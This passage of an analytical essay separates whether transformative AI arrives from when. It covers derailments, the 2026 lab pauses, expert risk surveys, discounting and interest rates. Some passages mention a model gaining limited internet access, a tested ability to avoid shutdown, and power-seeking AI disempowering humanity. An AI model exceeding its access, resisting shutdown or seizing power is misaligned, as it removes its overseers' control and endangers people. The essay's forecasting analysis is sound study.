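The competing-risks formula gives 37%. The multiplication gives a different result because it counts as failures the futures in which AI arrives in, say, 2030 and a war breaks out in 2040. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders the error is probably small. If AGI is as hard as they think, it would arrive only shortly before the deadline, so a derailment could prevent it during nearly the whole period. Their 38% doesn't apply to a forecast that expects AGI by 2030.

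### Delay or prevention

In the table, the combined chance of derailment falls from 62% for 2043 to 28% for 2100. If derailments were permanent, the later deadline could only raise that chance, since it allows another 57 years for wars and pandemics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that by 2100 only a "durable inability" to build AGI would matter. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because each assumes that the technical conditions hold by its own deadline, but most derailments before 2043 would evidently only delay AGI.

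They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war before 2043, so the chance of one before 2100 must be at least 40%. If there is a 10% chance that war rules out AGI this century, then a severe war, if one happens, has at most a 25% chance of doing so.

Treating delays as permanent stops can seriously distort a forecast. A 62% chance of derailment, spread evenly over 20 years, is a hazard of 4.9% a year. If the competing-risks formula treats this as the hazard of a permanent stop, and AI's hazard is 4% a year, π falls to 45%. Their 28% by 2100 corresponds to a hazard of 0.4% a year, which gives a π of 90%. Even that may be too low, because an "inability" that lasts until 2100 could end in 2110.

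Short-range forecasts reveal little about which kind of event a forecaster has in mind. The next table takes AI at 4% a year and compares a permanent stop at 0.5% a year with an equally likely halt that lasts ten years, allowing for one halt at most:

| AI arrives within | No interruption | Ten-year halt | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| 50 years | 86% | 85% | 80% |
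| 100 years | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 89% |

At 25 years, the probabilities under the halt and the stop differ by less than two percentage points, although only one of the two leaves π at 100%.

A depression is the clearest delay among Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five derailments. It could cut investment in chips for a decade, but economies recover, and the knowledge of how to train models would survive. A pandemic would also cause a delay, unless it killed so many people that nobody could restart the industry. The effects of war range more widely, from a blockade that interrupts the supply of chips to human extinction. The remaining category, delays that AI itself causes, could range just as widely.

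Regulation is harder to classify, because laws last only as long as governments enforce them. Suppose every country bans the training of more capable AI, and the ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It would probably hold for more than 30 years, and would have a 13% chance of lasting a century. But if the annual chance of collapse stays at 2%, the ban is certain to fail eventually, and AI development will resume after what may be a long delay. A ban can make it possible that transformative AI never arrives only if its annual chance of collapse shrinks towards zero, or if something else permanently stops AI while the ban holds.

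### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause. The first was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News described the incident as an autonomous cyberattack in its headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The second was early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework.

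According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a second pause halted training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Later that month, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company was training again and had resumed internal use of its most advanced systems.

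In both cases the models' capabilities helped cause the pause, so these small pauses were not independent of AI progress. If larger pauses follow the same pattern, they will tend to come when transformative AI is close.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

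A six-week delay at one company postpones the date at which AI becomes dangerous by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so only part of the work is held up. Lifland also gives estimates for a rule requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out 14 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that goes to research on new capabilities.

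| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
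| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | about a year |

The estimates for the waits assume that companies keep observing them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results from the same group's model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

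These forecasts all come from one family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence. But even if they are several times too low, the measures only change when AI arrives and leave π the same. In the example with AI at 4% a year and no permanent stop, a three-day delay lowers the chance of arrival within 25 years by about 0.01 percentage points and a one-year delay lowers it by 1.5 points, but AI is still certain to arrive eventually.

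A delay can affect π indirectly, because competing events can still happen during it. If the chance of a permanent stop is 0.5% a year, postponing AI by ten years lowers the probability that it ever arrives from 89% to 85%. A delay also gives governments time to act. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which reproduces the announcement, argued that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, since it was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow progress for longer than six weeks, but it wouldn't prevent anything.

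Proposals for a larger slowdown are also mostly about timing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the group's view as that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A forecaster who expected this plan to succeed should move the expected date later and adjust π only for the extra years of exposure to war and other disasters.

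The pause proposed in Lifland's December post has no fixed end date. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and aim to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". This is a delay if researchers learn how in 2045, but a permanent prohibition if they never do and the agreement holds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that countries adopt such a rule before dangerous AI arrives, and a 10% chance that they then keep it forever without meeting its condition. The rule adds two percentage points to the probability of "never", while the other 18 points go to futures in which AI arrives after the rule ends, unless something else stops it first. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. If he is right that it is infeasible, the 20% is too high,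 and a lasting prohibition adds less than two points to "never".

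## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the horizon they are given for

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on whether transformative AI arrives, when it arrives, whether a catastrophe follows, and how long that takes. Most published estimates combine all four in one number, usually given for a date such as 2100.

### Risk by a date

To find the risk by year T, add up the contributions of all the years in which AI could arrive:

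P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(AI arrives in year a) × c(a) × G(T − a)

The sum runs over every year a up to T. Here c(a) is the chance that an arrival in year a ever leads to catastrophe, and G(s) is the chance that the catastrophe comes within s years of arrival, given that it comes at all. Without a deadline, G rises to 1. If c is also the same for every arrival date, the sum becomes π × c, which does not depend on the arrival dates.

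Suppose that Ada and Leo both think AI has a 90% chance of ever arriving and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. They also agree about the delay: half of the catastrophes that follow come within 20 years, half of the rest within the next 20, and so on. They disagree only about when AI will arrive:

| AI arrives in | Catastrophe by 2100 after such an arrival | Ada | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
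| 2040 | 17.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 2060 | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| 2080 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2120 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Never | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Catastrophe by 2100** | | **14%** | **3.5%** |
| **Catastrophe ever** | | **18%** | **18%** |

Leo's estimate of the risk by 2100 is a quarter of Ada's, although they agree about the eventual risk. Mia shares Ada's dates but thinks AI has only a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 is 3.6%, almost the same as Leo's, but her estimate of the eventual risk is 4.5%, much lower than his. In a survey that asked only about 2100, Leo and Mia would look equally sceptical.

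The example assumes that c doesn't depend on the arrival date. If the extra decades gave researchers time to make AI safer, so that c was 10% for arrivals after 2100, Leo's eventual risk would fall to 12% while his figure for 2100 stayed at 3.5%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%, according to Hadshar. The experts also placed a larger share of the risk before 2050. Their median for 2050 was 1.1%, over a third of their figure for 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.03%, less than a tenth of their 2100 figure.

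In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to find out what was behind such disagreements. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to say more than 10%. Over eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts, argued online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

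The main question for the forecasters was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The collapse only had to begin by 2100. One sceptic raised his forecast partly because he realised that a disaster this century would count even if the last people died in 2220.

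The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public as the reason, so the debate itself may have contributed even less than these small changes suggest. The final medians on the main question, together with answers to other questions from the project, were:

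| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows over 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

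"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The two groups give almost the same probability that it will arrive this century. Dividing the first row by the third gives the risk by 2100 if powerful AI arrives by then, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The gap between the groups is as wide as in the first row, so it must come from disagreement about when in the century powerful AI arrives, whether catastrophe follows, or how long that takes.

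The sceptics think powerful AI will probably exist by 2100, but their median date for AI displacing humans is 350 years later. Rosenberg and colleagues report several reasons for this gap: many important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and companies or governments might choose not to deploy the technology widely. The Forecasting Research Institute still lists the gap as a question for further research. By comparison, the median researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

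The date of 2450 also partly reflects doubts about whether displacement will happen at all. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that those three gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening. Some participants added that displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad.

### Do they disagree only about when?

Karger proposed a simple reading in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Both groups are worried, he said, but they have "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern". Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics weren't confident things would go well and just expected it to take longer for them to go badly. The evidence is the question about severe harm, which participants also answered by period:

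| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These figures are medians, so they needn't add up to 100%, and the sceptics' come to almost 110%. The sceptics' total risk is 30% if we subtract the last row from 100%, but about 40% if we add the first three rows.

Either way, the two groups differ greatly on timing. The concerned group's forecast resembles Nora's, since it places nearly all of the risk in this century. If 2100 arrived without severe harm, a person with the concerned group's median views should put the chance of any by 3023 at about 6%. A person with the sceptics' median views should then be more worried, putting it at 35%, or 24% if their total is 30%.

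But severe harm is much broader than existential catastrophe. It includes the human population falling by more than half, and people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10 (in 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7). The largest part of the risk the sceptics forecast before 2100 is a 4% chance that people deliberately use AI to make life that bad, for example through a global surveillance state. Extinction makes up less than a hundredth of the risk they forecast for that period, compared with roughly two-thirds for the concerned group.

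So the comparison that seems to reconcile the groups changes both the horizon and the outcome:

| | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% against 20% | no forecast |
| Any severe harm | 7.6% against 35% | 30% against 40% |

Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups from 167 to just under 5. Extending the horizon then reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, broadening the outcome widens the gap from 20 to 27, but extending the horizon then narrows it to 10. Karger's reading therefore holds fairly well for severe harm, but the figures can't show whether it also holds for extinction.

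The missing forecast, the sceptics' 1,000-year risk of extinction, could vary widely depending on how much of the severe harm they expect after 2100 is extinction. If extinction made up the same small share of severe harm after 2100 as before, their risk would be about 0.2%. The same assumption gives the concerned group 26%, so the two groups would still disagree by a factor of more than 100. If all the severe harm the sceptics expect after 2100 were extinction, their risk would be at least 22%, and the groups would disagree almost entirely about timing.

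The participants disagreed about both whether and when AI would cause a catastrophe. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James disagreed largely about timing. He said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take a long time to build superintelligence, some time for it to become misaligned, and a long time again for it to kill everyone. Another sceptic, Blake, doubted that AI would want to kill everyone at all. He argued that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Xander, from the concerned group, replied to arguments of this kind that an AI expanding into space would need Earth's resources most at the beginning, when leaving them to humans would hinder it most.

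One of the project's forecasting questions provides a rough test of whether the sceptics doubted only that AI would have large effects soon. If so, learning that the world economy had grown by over 15% in a year before 2070 should make them much more worried. Five would raise their risk estimates, four would not change them and two would lower them. The test is imperfect because the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so such growth would also be evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, as the concerned participant Stella pointed out.

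### A test with extinction alone

After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants about extinction on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar sets the answers beside the same respondents' tournament forecasts, which made no such assumption:

| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
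| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

In the first row, the experts' figure is nine times the superforecasters'. Assuming an early date for AGI reduces the ratio to six, and also extending the horizon by a century reduces it to just over two. This supports Karger's reading better than the 1,000-year question does, because the outcome is extinction throughout. With the longer horizon, the superforecasters triple their estimate while the experts barely change theirs, so the superforecasters seem to expect a longer delay between AGI and extinction.

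The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later questions were about "human extinction", with no cause given. Karger reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and that experts of all kinds put it at 6%, the same figures as in the second row. So the assumption about AGI may have added much less than Hadshar's comparison suggests, and some of the increase by 2200 could be from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The AI experts also gave only 3% by 2100 when the assumption was a year of 15% growth instead of AGI, perhaps for Stella's reason.

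If we take the answers at face value anyway, they limit how much an earlier arrival of AGI could raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk. In the same follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 13%. If they were certain of it, their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to 1%, which is half the experts' estimate without that assumption. The rest of the gap reflects disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives.

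Evidence since then is mostly about when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This gives superforecasters good reason to move their dates earlier, but it is only indirect evidence about whether AI would kill anyone.

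The 2023 participants had a similar problem when they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Much of the risk that sceptics forecast lies after 2100, and events by 2030 can provide little evidence about it.

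### Estimates that assume AI arrives

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume HLMI and divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, good and bad. The mean for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%. This is an estimate of c, the chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives, with no deadline. The panel's mean probability of HLMI ever arriving was between about 82% and 96%. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 15–17% chance that catastrophe will happen, provided that the people who doubted HLMI would arrive had the same view of its consequences as everyone else.

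In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a question very similar to Müller and Bostrom's, and the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 14% and then 9%. The 18% in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey owes a lot to people at the AGI conferences, who gave 24%, while the 100 most cited authors gave 8%. That survey also set a lower bar for HLMI. Given these differences, the fall from 18% to 9% doesn't show that experts' fears have halved.

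In 2023 each participant also answered one of three direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

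Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the first two rows show the effect of a deadline. The effect is small, and the 1.8-point difference between the means could easily be chance. Either the researchers surveyed expect almost all of the risk to fall within a century, or they read a question without a date as being about the next century. The third row describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Respondents still gave it higher probabilities, which suggests that the wording mattered more than the horizon.

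Answers to the direct questions are also hard to reconcile with answers to the one that assumed HLMI. If only HLMI could cause extinction, assuming that it exists should raise the risk, but the mean was 9% with the assumption and 16.2% without it. Dividing one of these figures by the other therefore won't give a believable π. Some respondents may have thought that weaker AI could do the damage, or counted disempowerment as less than "extremely bad". Having to divide 100% among five categories probably also left less for the worst one.

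*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the question without a deadline for a Harvard audience and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Most of the difference from AI researchers' answers probably comes from who chose to attend, but the added word may have led some people to leave out futures in which governments slow AI down.

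### Estimates with a deadline

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, built the deadline into each step of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The first is the chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. The others are the chances that people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

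Dividing by the first factor gives a 7.9% risk of catastrophe by 2070 if the systems become feasible by then. This figure still excludes catastrophes after 2070, so it isn't the eventual risk. Systems that first become feasible in 2065, for example, would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline. Carlsmith noted that a later date would raise his number, as would assuming that advanced systems exist.

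He later raised his estimate to over 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Earlier arrival alone can't explain the increase within his original calculation, because raising the first factor to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step, or given more weight to scenarios outside the six steps.

In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers include every other cause. The typical respondent expected AGI by 2033, 67 years before the cutoff. For someone who expects AGI that soon, a forecast to 2100 may cover nearly all the risk they see, but it leaves out most of the risk that the sceptics of 2023 saw.

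The estimates differ in what they assume, what they count and when they stop:

| Estimate | Assumes AI arrives? | What counts | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Yes | Existential catastrophe | None | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | None | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | No | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 5% (median) |
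| Carlsmith | No | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | No | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Concerned group, 2023 | No | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI | 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | No | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) |

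Three of the rows list a forecast of 5%, each for a different question. The 2022 superforecasters and experts can be compared directly because they answered the same question. Some of the other rows can be compared in one direction, because a later deadline or a broader outcome cannot lower a consistent forecaster's probability. The concerned group gave 20% for extinction or collapse by 2100, while the typical AI researcher gave 5% for a broader outcome with no deadline. The concerned group is therefore more pessimistic, and the mismatch between the questions makes the gap look smaller than it is.

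The same reasoning doesn't work for Carlsmith and the superforecasters, because they forecast different outcomes. His includes futures in which billions of people survive without any power, while theirs requires nearly everyone to die. His 5% is 13 times their 0.38% and has an earlier deadline, but we can't conclude from this that the real gap is even larger. Nor can we conclude that the safety leaders, at 25%, are more worried than the concerned group, at 20%. One of the leaders put extinction below 10% and gave disempowerment a significant chance, adding that such a future might not even be bad.

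## How decisions change once the two are separated

Suppose Ruth gives transformative AI a 50% chance of ever arriving. If it does arrive, she thinks it will come within 20 years, with every year equally likely. Carl, as before, is certain it will arrive, with a constant hazard and a median of 20 years. So both put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 50%.

A foundation asks Ruth and Carl about a ten-year training programme for safety researchers, which will be worth the money only if transformative AI arrives during those ten years. Ruth puts the chance at 25% and Carl at 29%, so they would probably give the same advice.

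Next, the foundation asks about a permanent institution that would help governments manage the arrival of AI, whenever that is. The benefit comes only on arrival, and a later benefit is worth less today. If the discount rate is δ a year, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−δt) of its full value. The average of this factor over all the possible dates, counting "never" as zero, is the expected discount factor:

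| Discount rate | Ruth | Carl | Carl's figure divided by Ruth's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.2 |

At 10%, Carl and Ruth still nearly agree. At 2%, the institution is worth 50% more to Carl than to Ruth, and if it costs half of its eventual benefit, he should build it and she shouldn't.

The difference reverses for investments that pay off only without transformative AI. If transformative AI would make private pensions pointless, for better or worse, a pension due in 40 years has a 50% chance of being useful on Ruth's view and a 25% chance on Carl's.

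Their plans also change differently as time passes. Ruth's hazard starts at 2.5% a year, below Carl's 3.5%, but it rises as fewer years remain in which AI could arrive. After about 11 years without AI, she has more reason than Carl to prepare for the next year, and just before year 20 her hazard reaches 5%. If AI has not arrived by year 20, her hazard drops to zero and she stops preparing, while Carl continues as before.

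### The general rule

Let f(t) be the probability per year that AI arrives at time t. The value today of a benefit of 1 on arrival is

V = ∫ e^(−δt) f(t) dt = π × E[e^(−δT) | AI arrives]

where T is the arrival date and the integral runs over all future dates. The second form follows because f(t) is π times the conditional density. At a discount rate of 2%, Ruth's value is 0.5 × 0.82 and Carl's is 1 × 0.63.

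As the discount rate falls to zero, the conditional factor rises to 1 and V approaches π, so a perfectly patient person cares only about whether AI arrives, not when. A higher discount rate gives timing more influence, though doubling π still doubles V. If AI comes at all, Ruth expects it sooner than Carl does. At a 10% discount rate, her conditional factor is 1.7 times his, which nearly makes up for her lower π. At 2%, it is only 1.3 times his.

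A project's durability affects its value in the same way as the funder's patience. If a safety technique loses 8% of its usefulness each year as AI systems change, a funder with a 2% discount rate should value it as if the rate were 10%. A legal framework or an endowed university department may lose very little usefulness, so its value depends much more on π.

### Changing the date and changing whether it comes

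Some actions move the arrival date and others change the probability that AI ever arrives. The formula for V gives an exchange rate between the two. Bringing every arrival forward by a short time of Δ years raises V by a fraction of about δΔ. Raising π by one percentage point, with the same conditional timing, raises it by 0.01/π. One point of π is therefore worth as much as moving the date by

Δ = 0.01 / (π × δ) years

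For Ruth, whose discount rate is 2%, this is one year. At a 10% rate, it is about ten weeks. The same exchange rate applies to someone who expects AI to be a disaster and wants to postpone or prevent it.

Subsidies for chip factories mostly affect the date, while preventing a war that would permanently end AI research affects π. An agreement between governments could affect either, depending on whether it lasts, so a patient funder should care a good deal about how it would end. According to the interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the dangers visible in existing systems.

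Ruth and Carl should also pay for different information. Suppose again that the institution costs 0.5 and brings a benefit of 1 on arrival, that they must decide now, and that they use a 2% discount rate. Ruth's V is 0.41, so she doesn't build it without more information. If she could find out for certain whether AI will ever arrive, there is a 50% chance she would learn that it will. She would then build the institution, which would be worth 0.82, for a net gain of 0.32. The information is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 to her.

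Learning only when AI would arrive, if it does, is worth nothing to her. Even if that date were tomorrow, there would still be a 50% chance that AI never arrives, and the institution would be worth no more than it costs. Carl, by contrast, has no use for information about whether AI will arrive, but if he knew the date, he could avoid building the institution when AI was more than 35 years away. That is worth 0.055 to him.

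Ruth should therefore fund research into whether some human work can never be automated, or whether a ban could last indefinitely, while Carl should fund better forecasts of computing power and algorithmic progress.

### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed published analysis of a decision about timing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, but would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

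His first model compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out launching later. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

Bostrom's next model adds that option. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research progresses. The expected number of remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, is

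E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch, and the second counts the years after it for those who are still alive and survive the launch. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is 3.2 years. Waiting that long lowers the risk to 9.8% and raises life expectancy from 1,120 years, for an immediate launch, to 1,169.

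This model assumes that a pause always ends on schedule. Bostrom warns that a pause could instead become a "permaban", but he leaves that risk out of his equations. He suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by the time they are old, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks the danger is smallest when a leading company pauses alone, because its pause ends once a competitor catches up. He considers it greater under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere else.

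It makes a large difference. If a pause becomes permanent, people get their original 40 years. In the example, the pause adds 49 years to life expectancy and permanence would cost 1,129, so a 4.3% chance of permanence cancels the whole benefit. The risk can also build up during the pause:

| Chance per year that the pause becomes permanent | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 1.9 years |
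| above 3.3% | none |

These results depend on the enormous benefit Bostrom assumes and on his choice to count only people alive today. Because 2.5% of them die each year, waiting for AI has the same effect as a 2.5% annual discount rate. A launch in 150 years would reach only 2% of them, so it would be almost as bad as no launch at all. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would consider a very late launch much better than none, and would therefore have more reason both to accept a long delay and to fear a permanent one.

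In another model, Bostrom assumes that AGI is certain to become available, after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and asks how long to pause before deploying it. This assumption is reasonable for choosing the length of the pause, because that decision comes up only once AGI exists, and by then Ruth and Carl no longer disagree. The best pause is often between a few months and a few years, because safety research would probably go fastest just after researchers first have the real system to study.

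Bostrom also finds that reaching AGI sooner would be better in many scenarios, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The "swift to harbor" part does depend on π, because speeding up AI research costs money whether or not AGI is possible, but brings the benefit only if it is. Ruth should multiply Bostrom's estimate of the benefit by 0.5 before comparing it with the cost.

### What interest rates can reveal

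Investors who expect transformative AI should save less and borrow more, because extra money will matter less later if AI makes everyone rich, and savings will be useless if it kills everyone. This pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term rates can therefore be used to forecast when AI will arrive.

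Chow, Halperin and Mazlish quantify the argument in the blog post that preceded the paper. Based on Cotra's estimates, they assume that transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year at first and a 4% chance later. They also assume a 15% chance that it then causes extinction, and that otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.8%. Their model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI has no chance of arriving. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the market is wrong.

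Investors who thought AI would never arrive would accept low rates, just as those who expected it late would. A bond that matures in 30 years has the same price whether investors expect AI in year 40 or not at all. "Late" and "never" are easy to confuse. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) begins by asking whether AGI is coming, then reports the argument that market prices imply it isn't coming "for some time".

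The never-probability also limits how far rates can rise. If AI never arrives, a bond is worth as much as it would have been without any prospect of AI, so that prospect can't lower its price by more than a fraction π. For a bond that matures in h years, this limits the rise in the yearly rate to roughly

−ln(1 − π) / h

With π at 50%, the limit for a 30-year bond is a little over two percentage points. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 50% chance of AI by 2027, "and the same yearly probability thereafter", would raise 30-year rates by 13 points. The second condition makes AI certain to arrive eventually. If AI had no chance of arriving after 2027, the rise would be only a little over two points.

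Putting Ruth's and Carl's forecasts into the same model gives approximately these real rates:

| Bond matures in | Ruth | Carl | No chance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 30 years | 5.2% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 50 years | 4.3% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

The two forecasts imply nearly the same rate on a 20-year bond but different rates on a 50-year bond. In principle, the difference between medium and very long rates therefore contains information about "whether". Few bonds that long exist, though. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real rate of −2.4%, far below what either forecast implies.

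Chow and colleagues include one check that resembles a competing event, a chance that the economy stops growing for good. They find that even with a 20% chance of this by 2053, 30-year rates are still 2.1 points higher than without AI, instead of about three points higher.

They also advise anyone who disagrees with the market to bet that rates will rise, or to borrow now and spend the money on good causes. Borrowing is riskier for Ruth than for Carl. Carl sees a 35% chance of having to repay a loan due in 30 years in a world without transformative AI, and Ruth sees a 50% chance.

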